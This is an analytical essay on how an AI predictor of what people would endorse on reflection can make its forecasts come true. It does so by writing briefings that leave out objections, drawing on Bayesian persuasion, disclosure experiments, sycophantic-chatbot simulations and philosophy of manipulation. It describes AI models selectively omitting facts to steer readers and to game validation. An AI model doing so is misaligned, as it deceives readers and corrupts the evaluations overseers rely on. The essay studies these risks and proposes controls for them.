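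Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates those 30 and also 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent.

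No honest investigation can do better. A rational judge's beliefs have to average 30% across all the results she might see. If she convicts in a share $x$ of cases, her belief in guilt is at least 50% in those cases and at least zero in the rest, so

$$0.3 \ge 0.5x, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad x \le 0.6.$$

The judge isn't mistaken about the odds, but the investigation doesn't help her. She gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence.

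The same arithmetic can produce a self-confirming validation. Suppose that 30 out of 100 policies would work, and that people endorse a policy once they think it is at least 50% likely to work. A writer who designed the research as the prosecutor does could get people to endorse 60 of them. A predictor that forecast those 60 endorsements would be right every time, although fully informed people would endorse only 30 policies.

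Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result once he knows it. The writer of a briefing usually can leave results out, but *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that a sender can still produce the same spread of beliefs by drawing several results from a suitable test and revealing only the most favorable one. For example, suppose the prosecutor's test incriminates every guilty defendant and 24.4% of innocent ones. If he runs it twice, with independent results, the chance that at least one incriminates an innocent defendant is $1 - 0.756^2$, or about 3 in 7. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, even if she knows that he ran the test twice and showed her only the result that favored him more.

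### When silence counts as bad news

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, explain how readers can defeat some kinds of selection. Suppose a writer knows how much a policy would save the typical household, can prove it, and wants readers to expect as large a saving as possible. Readers know only that the figure is between £0 and £100. If they took silence to mean £50, every writer with a higher figure would publish it. Readers would then take silence to mean a figure below £50, or about £25 on average, so writers with more than £25 would publish too. The argument repeats until only a writer with a figure of £0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

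Milgrom's version requires that communication costs nothing and that the reader can detect any withholding. The reader then does best to be extremely sceptical, and the writer's best response is to disclose everything. In the ten-fact example, a reader who knows there are five facts on each side but sees only two of those against can work out that the other three are missing and go back to 50%.

Scepticism is less useful when the writer has a good excuse for leaving things out, because the reader avoids being misled but learns very little. Suppose a briefing has room for only three facts, and the reader knows that the writer chose them from ten but not how many of the ten are favourable. Each fact has a 60% chance of being favourable if the policy works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If the reader took three favourable facts at face value, their belief that the policy works would rise to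 77%. But a writer with ten facts will have at least three favourable ones 99% of the time if the policy works and 83% of the time if it doesn't. A reader who allows for this should put the chance that the policy works at only 54%. If the writer had 50 facts to choose from, the reader would learn almost nothing from three favourable ones.

### Readers who can't tell what is missing

People usually read a briefing because they don't know the subject, so they have little idea what the writer left out. Any short briefing omits most of what there is to say, so an omission isn't a warning sign in itself.

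A sceptical reader also needs to know which way the writer leans. A prosecutor's motive is obvious, but a predictor rewarded for accuracy gains from whichever result it has forecast. Readers who haven't seen the forecast don't know which side's omissions to suspect, and they have even less reason to look for omissions if the researchers introduce the text as balanced.

Experiments suggest that people are too trusting even under simpler conditions. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who had two attributes to disclose instead of one revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious of an omission, but receivers did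 not become more suspicious.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) study a situation closer to a briefing, because their senders had more evidence than they could show. They recruited 414 students and assigned each to be a sender or a receiver for 30 rounds. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, drew some lettered balls from it, and chose which to show, up to a limit of one or three. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and receivers earned more for accurate ones.

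The table covers the last 15 rounds, when participants had some experience. The correlation is between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate, so a higher figure means receivers learned more.

| Most balls the sender could show | Balls available | Correlation | Average overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
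| 3 | 10 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

Receivers did allow for selection. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% when it was the only ball drawn and at 64% when the sender had 50 to choose from. But if every sender showed their best ball, an A from 50 would be almost no evidence of a red urn, because 50 draws from the yellow urn also include at least one A more than 99% of the time.

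An A kept some of its value because a minority of senders avoided misleading people. When senders could show three balls from 50, about 17% showed their best evidence if the urn was red but held it back if the urn was yellow. These senders earned less than those who always showed their best balls. A language model might have similar scruples, but a developer who keeps the predictors whose forecasts come true could select against those scruples.

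These receivers knew how many balls the sender had and what the sender wanted. Readers of a briefing know neither, so they may discount even less. But the students had no reason to care about an urn, and people may be warier on a political question.

Warning readers only partly solves the problem. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated perfectly rational users who talked with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the user stated an opinion on a yes-or-no question and the chatbot mentioned one of two facts, each about as strong as those in the ten-fact example. Sometimes it picked a fact at random, and sometimes it picked the true fact that best supported what the user had just said. The more often it picked facts to support the user's opinion, the larger the share of users who became at least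 99% sure of something false.

Users who knew that the chatbot might pick agreeable facts went wrong less often, but when it did so in at least a fifth of rounds, they still went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot limited to true facts misled these warned users more often than one that could make facts up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them. The simulations show that rational people can go wrong in this way, but not how often real people do. The simulated chatbot agreed with each user, whereas a predictor's briefing would push everyone towards the same forecast.

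### Two opposed briefings

A second writer with the opposite aim can supply what the first leaves out. In the ten-fact example, one writer lists the five facts for the policy and the other lists the five against. Someone who reads both ends up at 50% without needing to be sceptical or guess what is missing. On a single yes-or-no question, every relevant fact helps one side, so one of the writers always has a reason to report it.

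This restores full information only if each side knows the facts that help it and has room to list them. If the opposing writer finds only two of the five objections, the reader is back at 77%. Equal space can also mislead. Suppose eight facts support a policy and three count against it, and seeing all of them would take the reader to 88%. If each side may list only three, the reader sees three facts on each side and stays at 50%.

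Letting each side accuse the other of leaving things out may not help. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi analyse a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. They conclude that, without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination meant to persuade the court that the other side withheld something makes rulings worse. For briefings, one sensible safeguard would be to require anyone who alleges an omission to supply the missing fact.

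Competition can also help a reader when the AI advisers' goals are not exact opposites. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that several AI systems with different wrong goals can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned one. The main condition is that some weighted average of their goals comes close to the user's own. For example, if a reader cares equally about low cost and clean air, one adviser that aims only for low cost and another that aims only for clean air would meet this condition. If the reader wants an impartial assessment, two advisers that both aim to get the policy endorsed would fail it.

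In the paper's tests, rewording a prompt about films or ethical judgments soon produced goals varied enough to meet the condition. Two companies' standard models may not be that varied, and the six models in DeliberationBench moved people in much the same way. Researchers can get opposition more reliably by telling one model to argue for the policy and another to argue against it. Even then, *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) cautions that broad theoretical claims about several competing senders are delicate.

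### What fact-checking can certify

A fact-checker can certify that each statement in a briefing is true and that its source supports it. This limits how far the writer can move a reader. In the ten-fact example, no truthful briefing can take a face-value reader above 88%, whereas a writer free to invent facts could go much further. But the limit loosens when there are more facts to choose from. With 25 facts on each side, a writer who lists only the favourable ones can take the same reader above 99.9%.

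Checking statements one at a time can't certify that the selection is fair. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, find that genuine evidence may mislead a court when the litigant's private information is strong enough relative to what the evidence shows at face value. A model that has learned from thousands of documents about a policy may have a similar advantage over someone reading three pages. (Whether using that advantage wrongs the reader is a separate question.)

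Requiring a longer briefing helps in some cases. When senders in the experiment by Farina and colleagues had ten balls, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between the estimate and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. When they had 50 balls, the same change made no significant difference. Requiring writers to fill the available space would also achieve little, because senders with plenty of evidence to choose from already showed nearly as many balls as they could.

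Farina and colleagues point out that detecting selection takes either direct evidence of the sender's intent or a pattern across many disclosures. Such a pattern is easier to get from a model than from a journalist or a salesman. Researchers can have the predictor write 200 briefings on the same policy and compare them with a list of facts compiled by other people. If an important objection is on the list but appears in only five of the briefings, the predictor tends to omit it. People still have to judge which facts are important, and the comparison can't reveal an objection that the compilers also missed.

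## When informed agreement is idealization and when it is manipulation

Suppose Maria opposes a charge for driving into her city centre. She reads a briefing written by a language model and comes to support the charge. Every statement in the briefing is true. It gives five facts in favour of the charge and two against, and leaves out three other objections, including that the last buses leave before many hospital shifts end. Nobody had told the model to persuade her, though it had predicted that people like her would come to support the charge. A week later she learns that a model wrote the briefing and says she is glad she read it.

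Maria's change of view could be described as idealization, meaning that better information gave her a view with a better claim to be what she really values. It could also be described as manipulation, meaning that the choice of facts changed her view in a way that wronged her or failed to engage her judgment properly. Philosophers have theories of both, and these theories lead to different conclusions about her case.

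### What Maria would want with full information

Philosophers who explain a person's good by her desires usually mean the desires she would have if she were better informed, not the ones she has now. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates the reason with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so marrying him would do her no good.

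Richard Brandt called his 1979 version cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) summarizes it as a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly goes over every item that would affect her desires, drawing on accepted science, other publicly available evidence and logic. The desires that survive are the rational ones. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed person is more like an adviser to her actual self. Loeb (1995) quotes Railton's definition, on which a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she considered her present situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning.

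On either account, the test is whether Maria would still support the charge after learning the other three objections, regardless of who supplied the facts or whether anyone meant to persuade her. Being glad she read the briefing doesn't show that she would, because she still doesn't know about those objections.

Learning seven facts out of ten can move her further from her fully informed view. In the earlier ten-fact example, seven such facts took a reader from 50% to 77%, although all ten would have left her at 50%.

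So full-information accounts give a clear standard for judging the briefing if there is a single view that Maria would reach with all the facts, but critics doubt that there is.

Velleman objects that a person can represent the same fact vividly in more than one way, with different effects on her desires. A charge of £5 a day comes to £1,200 a year for someone who drives in on 240 days. Maria could picture a sandwich she goes without at lunch or a family holiday she can't take, and both pictures would be accurate. Telling her to represent the cost vividly doesn't settle which picture to use.

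Order raises a similar problem. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that two people who read the same books and have the same experiences in a different order may end up with different values. Order mattered even over a few minutes in Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment. Nobody can run the experiment with all the facts, so we can only guess how much of this path dependence would remain once people had learned them all.

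One person also may not be able to take in all the information. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view that includes every point of view a person would have in her possible lives. Sobel uses the example of a first kiss. Someone who has already had a few kisses can't find out what another would have been like as her first.

In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains Rosati's version of the difficulty by comparing the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. A person will have the same tastes whether she eats liquorice ice cream or peach. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no personality left on which to base a preference. Rosati also objects that a person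 may not care what her adviser wants. If Maria has little sympathy for children with asthma, the wishes of a more sympathetic Maria may not matter to her.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He suggests a more modest standard that Rosati might accept, which is what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. That seems enough for a road charge, because Maria can imagine commuting by bus without becoming someone else. It may not be enough for a DeliberationBench proposal to let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, because someone who had been in such a relationship for a year might judge it by tastes the relationship had given her.

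### Enoch's watch

Even if Maria has a single fully informed view, a philosopher who thinks her attitudes determine what is good for her must explain why the informed attitudes should count for more than the ones she has. David Enoch posed this challenge in *Why Idealize?* (2005), using a watch as an analogy. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a good battery tracks the time better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong.

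Enoch argues that it likewise makes sense to improve Maria's information if there is an independent truth about what is good for her. If her own response creates that truth, the improvement looks arbitrary, or like a way to get the answers the philosopher already wanted. Researchers who prefer one briefing to another face the same challenge, because they have to say what their preferred briefing does better.

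Sobel answers that there is an independent fact to get right, which is what an option would be like, not its value. This matters because a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the taster cleanses her palate between flavours and the testers vary the order. They can also run the test double-blind, so that not even its designer is aiming at a particular answer. These precautions don't assume that there is a flavour she ought to like.

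Enoch also thinks these theories have a natural reason to stick with actual desires, because part of their appeal is the idea that a person's good shouldn't be alien to her. Sobel finds this unconvincing because a flavour that someone would love if she tried it already suits her, even if she has no wish to try it. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply works best for matters of taste, and he grants that the analysis becomes more contentious elsewhere. A road charge affects other people, so Maria could know exactly what the charge would be like and still not know how to weigh a nurse's extra costs against a child's asthma.

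The reply gives researchers two usable standards. If Maria supports the charge only because she doesn't know about the buses, she supports a charge that nobody is proposing. The double-blind tasting suggests a second standard, independent of accuracy, that whoever designs the procedure shouldn't be aiming at a particular answer. A model that writes a briefing with its own forecast in its context doesn't clearly meet that second standard.

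### Choosing a way to reflect

Carlsmith goes further by contrasting people with an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote the goal of maximizing paperclips into a particular part of its design. Engineers could make this robot far better informed, then check that part to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. Human values are a tangle of beliefs, feelings and habits rather than a separate part, so nobody can hold Maria's values fixed while improving everything else about her. On the theory that Carlsmith is examining, her values are whatever the right process produces, which makes it hard to reject a process for changing them.

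Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel might well call it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would call it a more compelling vision of life. Carlsmith doubts that the theory can determine which view is true.

He considers three ways of picking the right process:

- Find one that is best whatever the person happens to think. Full information is the most promising candidate, but if facts can't tell her what to want for its own sake, having all of them won't resolve a conflict between two things she values.
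- Use the process that she favours now. But she may be torn about that too, or favour a process that locks in her mistakes.
- Use the process that she would favour after idealization. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system.

Carlsmith thinks that requiring a process to approve of itself is far too easy a test. A process that brainwashed someone into caring only about paperclips could leave her convinced that it had shown her what really matters. Maria's gratitude for the briefing is weak evidence for the same reason.

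Taking in full information may also require a mind very unlike ours. Carlsmith imagines himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, wanting a world full of light bouncing between tiny machines for reasons he can't explain to his former self. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and can't tell whether that would be a terrible mistake. The enlarged Carlsmith's preference is what Yudkowsky called a long-distance answer, and no survey could check an AI's prediction of it.

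Carlsmith allows that different processes might converge on similar answers, or at least agree on a good deal. If they don't, he thinks a person's hypothetical selves have only the authority over her that she chooses to give them.

If he is right, "what Maria would endorse on reflection" is too vague to predict until we specify how she reflects, for example by spending two hours with certain documents and discussing the issue with nine neighbours. A forecast of reflective endorsement should therefore name the procedure, as the separate forecasts for each group in the trial do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a related problem for AI systems in general. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone whose preferences change.

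### What the writer did to her

Theories of manipulation ask how the writer influenced Maria, not where she ought to have ended up.

On one kind of account, manipulation bypasses reason. The briefing then seems innocent, because Maria's reason was working normally when she read seven relevant facts and drew the conclusion they support. A defender of this account could still object to the omissions, arguing that a writer who properly engages someone's judgment has to give her the material it needs. They could also object to how the text persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't rule out that people treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. If Maria did so, part of the effect bypassed her judgment, even though every item on the list was a genuine reason.

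In *Manipulation* (2025), the philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, or an emotion or focus of attention that doesn't fit the situation. This account covers selective truth much more easily. Someone who reads a briefing with two objections will naturally assume that they are the main ones. Maria falsely believes that she has heard the case against the charge, although the briefing never stated this.

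Other philosophers hold that manipulation is hidden influence. Maria can see all the facts in the briefing but not how the model selected them. However, an honest encyclopedia entry doesn't list its omissions either, so this account has to specify which hidden things matter. One option is to count only influence that would stop working if the reader knew about it. By that test, a labeled briefing may not count as manipulation and may still be just as persuasive, since labels made no difference in the experiment on AI-written policy messages. Telling Maria about the three missing objections would be a different kind of disclosure and might well change her mind.

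The accounts also differ on whether it matters that nobody intended to steer her.

| Account | The writer left out objections to win Maria over | The writer left them out with no intention to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Usually not manipulation, because she weighed real reasons | The same, because only the route matters |
| Trickery | Manipulation | A mistake and not a trick, though her state of mind is just as faulty |
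| Hidden influence | Manipulation, if she couldn't see what the writer was doing | Unclear, because nobody was hiding anything |

A language model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it may have no intentions of the relevant kind, yet its omissions needn't be accidental. If a developer selected this predictor for forecasts that its own briefings had helped to come true, the briefings leave out objections because doing so helped the forecasts come true. A salesman's pitch can develop in the same way if he keeps the lines that sell, even if he has never thought about why they do.

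In that case it seems reasonable to apply the trickery account to the developer, the training and the model together, and the model's lack of intentions is a poor excuse. If the slant is only a leftover from the training data, the briefing misled Maria, but it's harder to say anyone manipulated her. The influence effect could be 11 points in both cases, so measuring it can't show which one occurred.

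### Does it matter who chose the facts?

Someone could argue that accurate information improves Maria's view no matter who supplies it. If cleaner air would prevent some cases of asthma, that is true whether a model or a doctor says it. Sobel remarks that it would be weird not to ask locals about restaurants for fear that the resulting desires would be alien. The obvious objection is that the supplier can choose which facts to include. The best reply is that any missing facts should be added, and that Maria has no reason to discard the ones she has.

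That reply is right about each fact but not about the whole set, and Maria can't follow the advice to add facts if she doesn't know any are missing.

An opposing position is that the source of the information matters because the supplier chose the opinion readers would end up with. If the model that wrote Maria's briefing can steer readers as closely as the writer in the invented reversed-target results, her new opinion may depend largely on what the model was aiming for.

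Carlsmith discusses a similar warning sign, that a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its content. He also gives the best objection to using it. People grow attached to their home town and family, and would have grown attached to different ones if they had been born elsewhere, but few regard this as brainwashing. Similarly, every student's opinions depend partly on who chose the syllabus.

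Someone who cares about provenance can narrow the complaint to cases where the selection of facts depended on the desired answer. A good teacher would teach the same syllabus whichever conclusion the class was heading towards, whereas a writer with a target picks the facts to suit it. A human lobbyist's briefing can have this fault while a model's does not. The complaint is too strong if it condemns every text with an aim, since an advocate who is open about which side she is on wrongs nobody.

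Defenders of deliberative polls emphasize procedure. Hewitt and colleagues list three worries about AI influence: it may give one political side an undemocratic advantage, move people without regard to the truth, or bypass their judgment. They argue that a deliberative poll reduces all three because nobody has to agree beforehand on which way opinion should move, participants hear facts they would otherwise have missed, and participants change their minds mainly by recognizing reasons they endorse.

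It is hard to explain why this procedure has authority and another doesn't. Someone has to decide how many experts speak, for how long, and what counts as balance, and Carlsmith suspects that these decisions involve value judgments that no neutral fact supports. The best reply is to stop claiming that the poll reveals Maria's true values and defend it only as a fair way of reaching an answer, like a jury. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose holding AI systems to standards that suit the systems' social roles and that stakeholders have negotiated.

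This is a good defence of a poll's legitimacy. But a poll's result can be legitimate and still differ from what its participants would think after ideal reflection, just as a jury's verdict can be legitimate and wrong. A developer who claims to predict the outcome of ideal reflection needs a further argument for treating the poll's result as the correct answer.

### Three tests and their failures

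Researchers could tell Maria how the model chose the facts and ask whether she accepts having changed her mind that way. If the model left out the bus timetable because readers who knew about it were harder to predict, she would probably object.

This test can pass a bad briefing, because a text can change the standards by which its reader judges it. If the briefing also persuaded Maria that the climate emergency justifies one-sided campaigning, she would approve of leaving out the objections when she heard about them. The test can also fail a good briefing. A man who dislikes AI may give up a false belief about vaccines after reading a fair and complete text, then disown the change when he learns that a model wrote the text. Researchers can avoid the first problem by asking people, before they read anything, which rules for selecting information they would accept. But many people won't have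 a view on such rules, and some will accept bad ones.

Another test is whether Maria would keep her view after a briefing that argued the other side. She would then learn about the three missing objections, and if they changed her mind back, her support had depended on not knowing them.

A sound view can fail this test if the other side has more material or better writers. A tobacco company in the 1950s could have filled a briefing with real studies that found no clear link between smoking and cancer, and some readers would have given up a true belief. An unsound view can pass, because people also hold on to prejudices after reading opposing arguments. Researchers also have to check for people who side with whatever they read last, which they can do by giving half the readers the briefings in the opposite order.

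The most demanding test is whether people would reach the same conclusion if they were informed in other fair ways. Maria can't reflect again from the beginning, so researchers have to use groups of similar people. One group might read a human-written briefing, another might search a closed library, and a third might hear a debate. If about the same share of each group supports the charge, the method made little difference overall, although individuals could still have reached different conclusions under different methods.

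Agreement between routes is misleading when all the routes contain the same mistake. A man in 1850 could have read the newspapers, listened to sermons or joined a debating society, and concluded each time that women shouldn't vote. Disagreement can be misleading too. Perhaps Maria cares equally about drivers who can't afford the charge and children who breathe the fumes. A well-run debate might leave her on one side and an equally good briefing on the other. Neither would have manipulated her, because her values don't settle the question. Someone also has to decide which routes are fair before seeing where they lead.

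For claims about reflective endorsement, this last test is still the most useful of the three, because disagreement between fair routes is itself a result. If 52% of people support a policy after one fair route and 60% after another, a forecast should give that range, since a single figure would be more precise than people's values are.

### Good influence and good evidence

Suppose a better briefing passes all three tests. Maria has heard the best objections, approves of how the model chose the facts, and holds a view she would have reached through any fair process. Her answer may still be very weak evidence that the predictor understands people like her.

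Consider two explanations for a correct forecast. Either the predictor can tell what people would endorse on reflection, or it is guessing. The match favours the first explanation only to the extent that a match is more likely if the predictor can tell. Suppose it forecasts that Maria will support the charge, and that if it can tell, it is right 90% of the time. If it is guessing but she reads its briefing, the forecast still comes true 85% of the time, because the briefing convinces most people. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now give the first a probability of

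$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.85} \approx 51\%.$$

If Maria reads an independent briefing instead, and a guess would be right half the time, the same match raises the probability to $0.90/(0.90+0.50)$, or about 64%. Neither calculation depends on whether the predictor's briefing was honest. For example, an excellent text on vaccine safety might lead 85% of its readers to a true belief. It would be a good influence on them, but their agreement would still be a poor test of the model that wrote it.

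A developer might reply that if independent reviewers find the briefing fair and complete, then whatever people endorse after reading it is their reflective endorsement, or as close as anyone can get, so the forecast was right. This may be true, but the evidence for it is the reviewers' work. The match between the forecast and the answers adds very little, since a slanted briefing could have produced the same match. It also gives little reason to trust the predictor on the next policy if nobody writes a briefing or holds a discussion, and the main attraction of predicting reflective endorsement was to avoid having to do those things.

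A manipulative briefing can also provide good evidence for a forecast. Suppose researchers instruct the model to write a slanted briefing against the charge, aiming for 40% support, and 64% of its readers support the charge anyway, matching the sealed forecast. The briefing was meant to manipulate readers, but its influence would have pushed support away from the forecast, so the match is much harder to explain as self-confirmation.

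The remedies are therefore different. Researchers can tell Maria who wrote the briefing, ask for her consent beforehand and give her the missing objections afterwards. These steps may right a wrong, but they don't make the answer she has already given more informative. Researchers need the trial's control group for that, even if the human-written briefing turns out to be worse.
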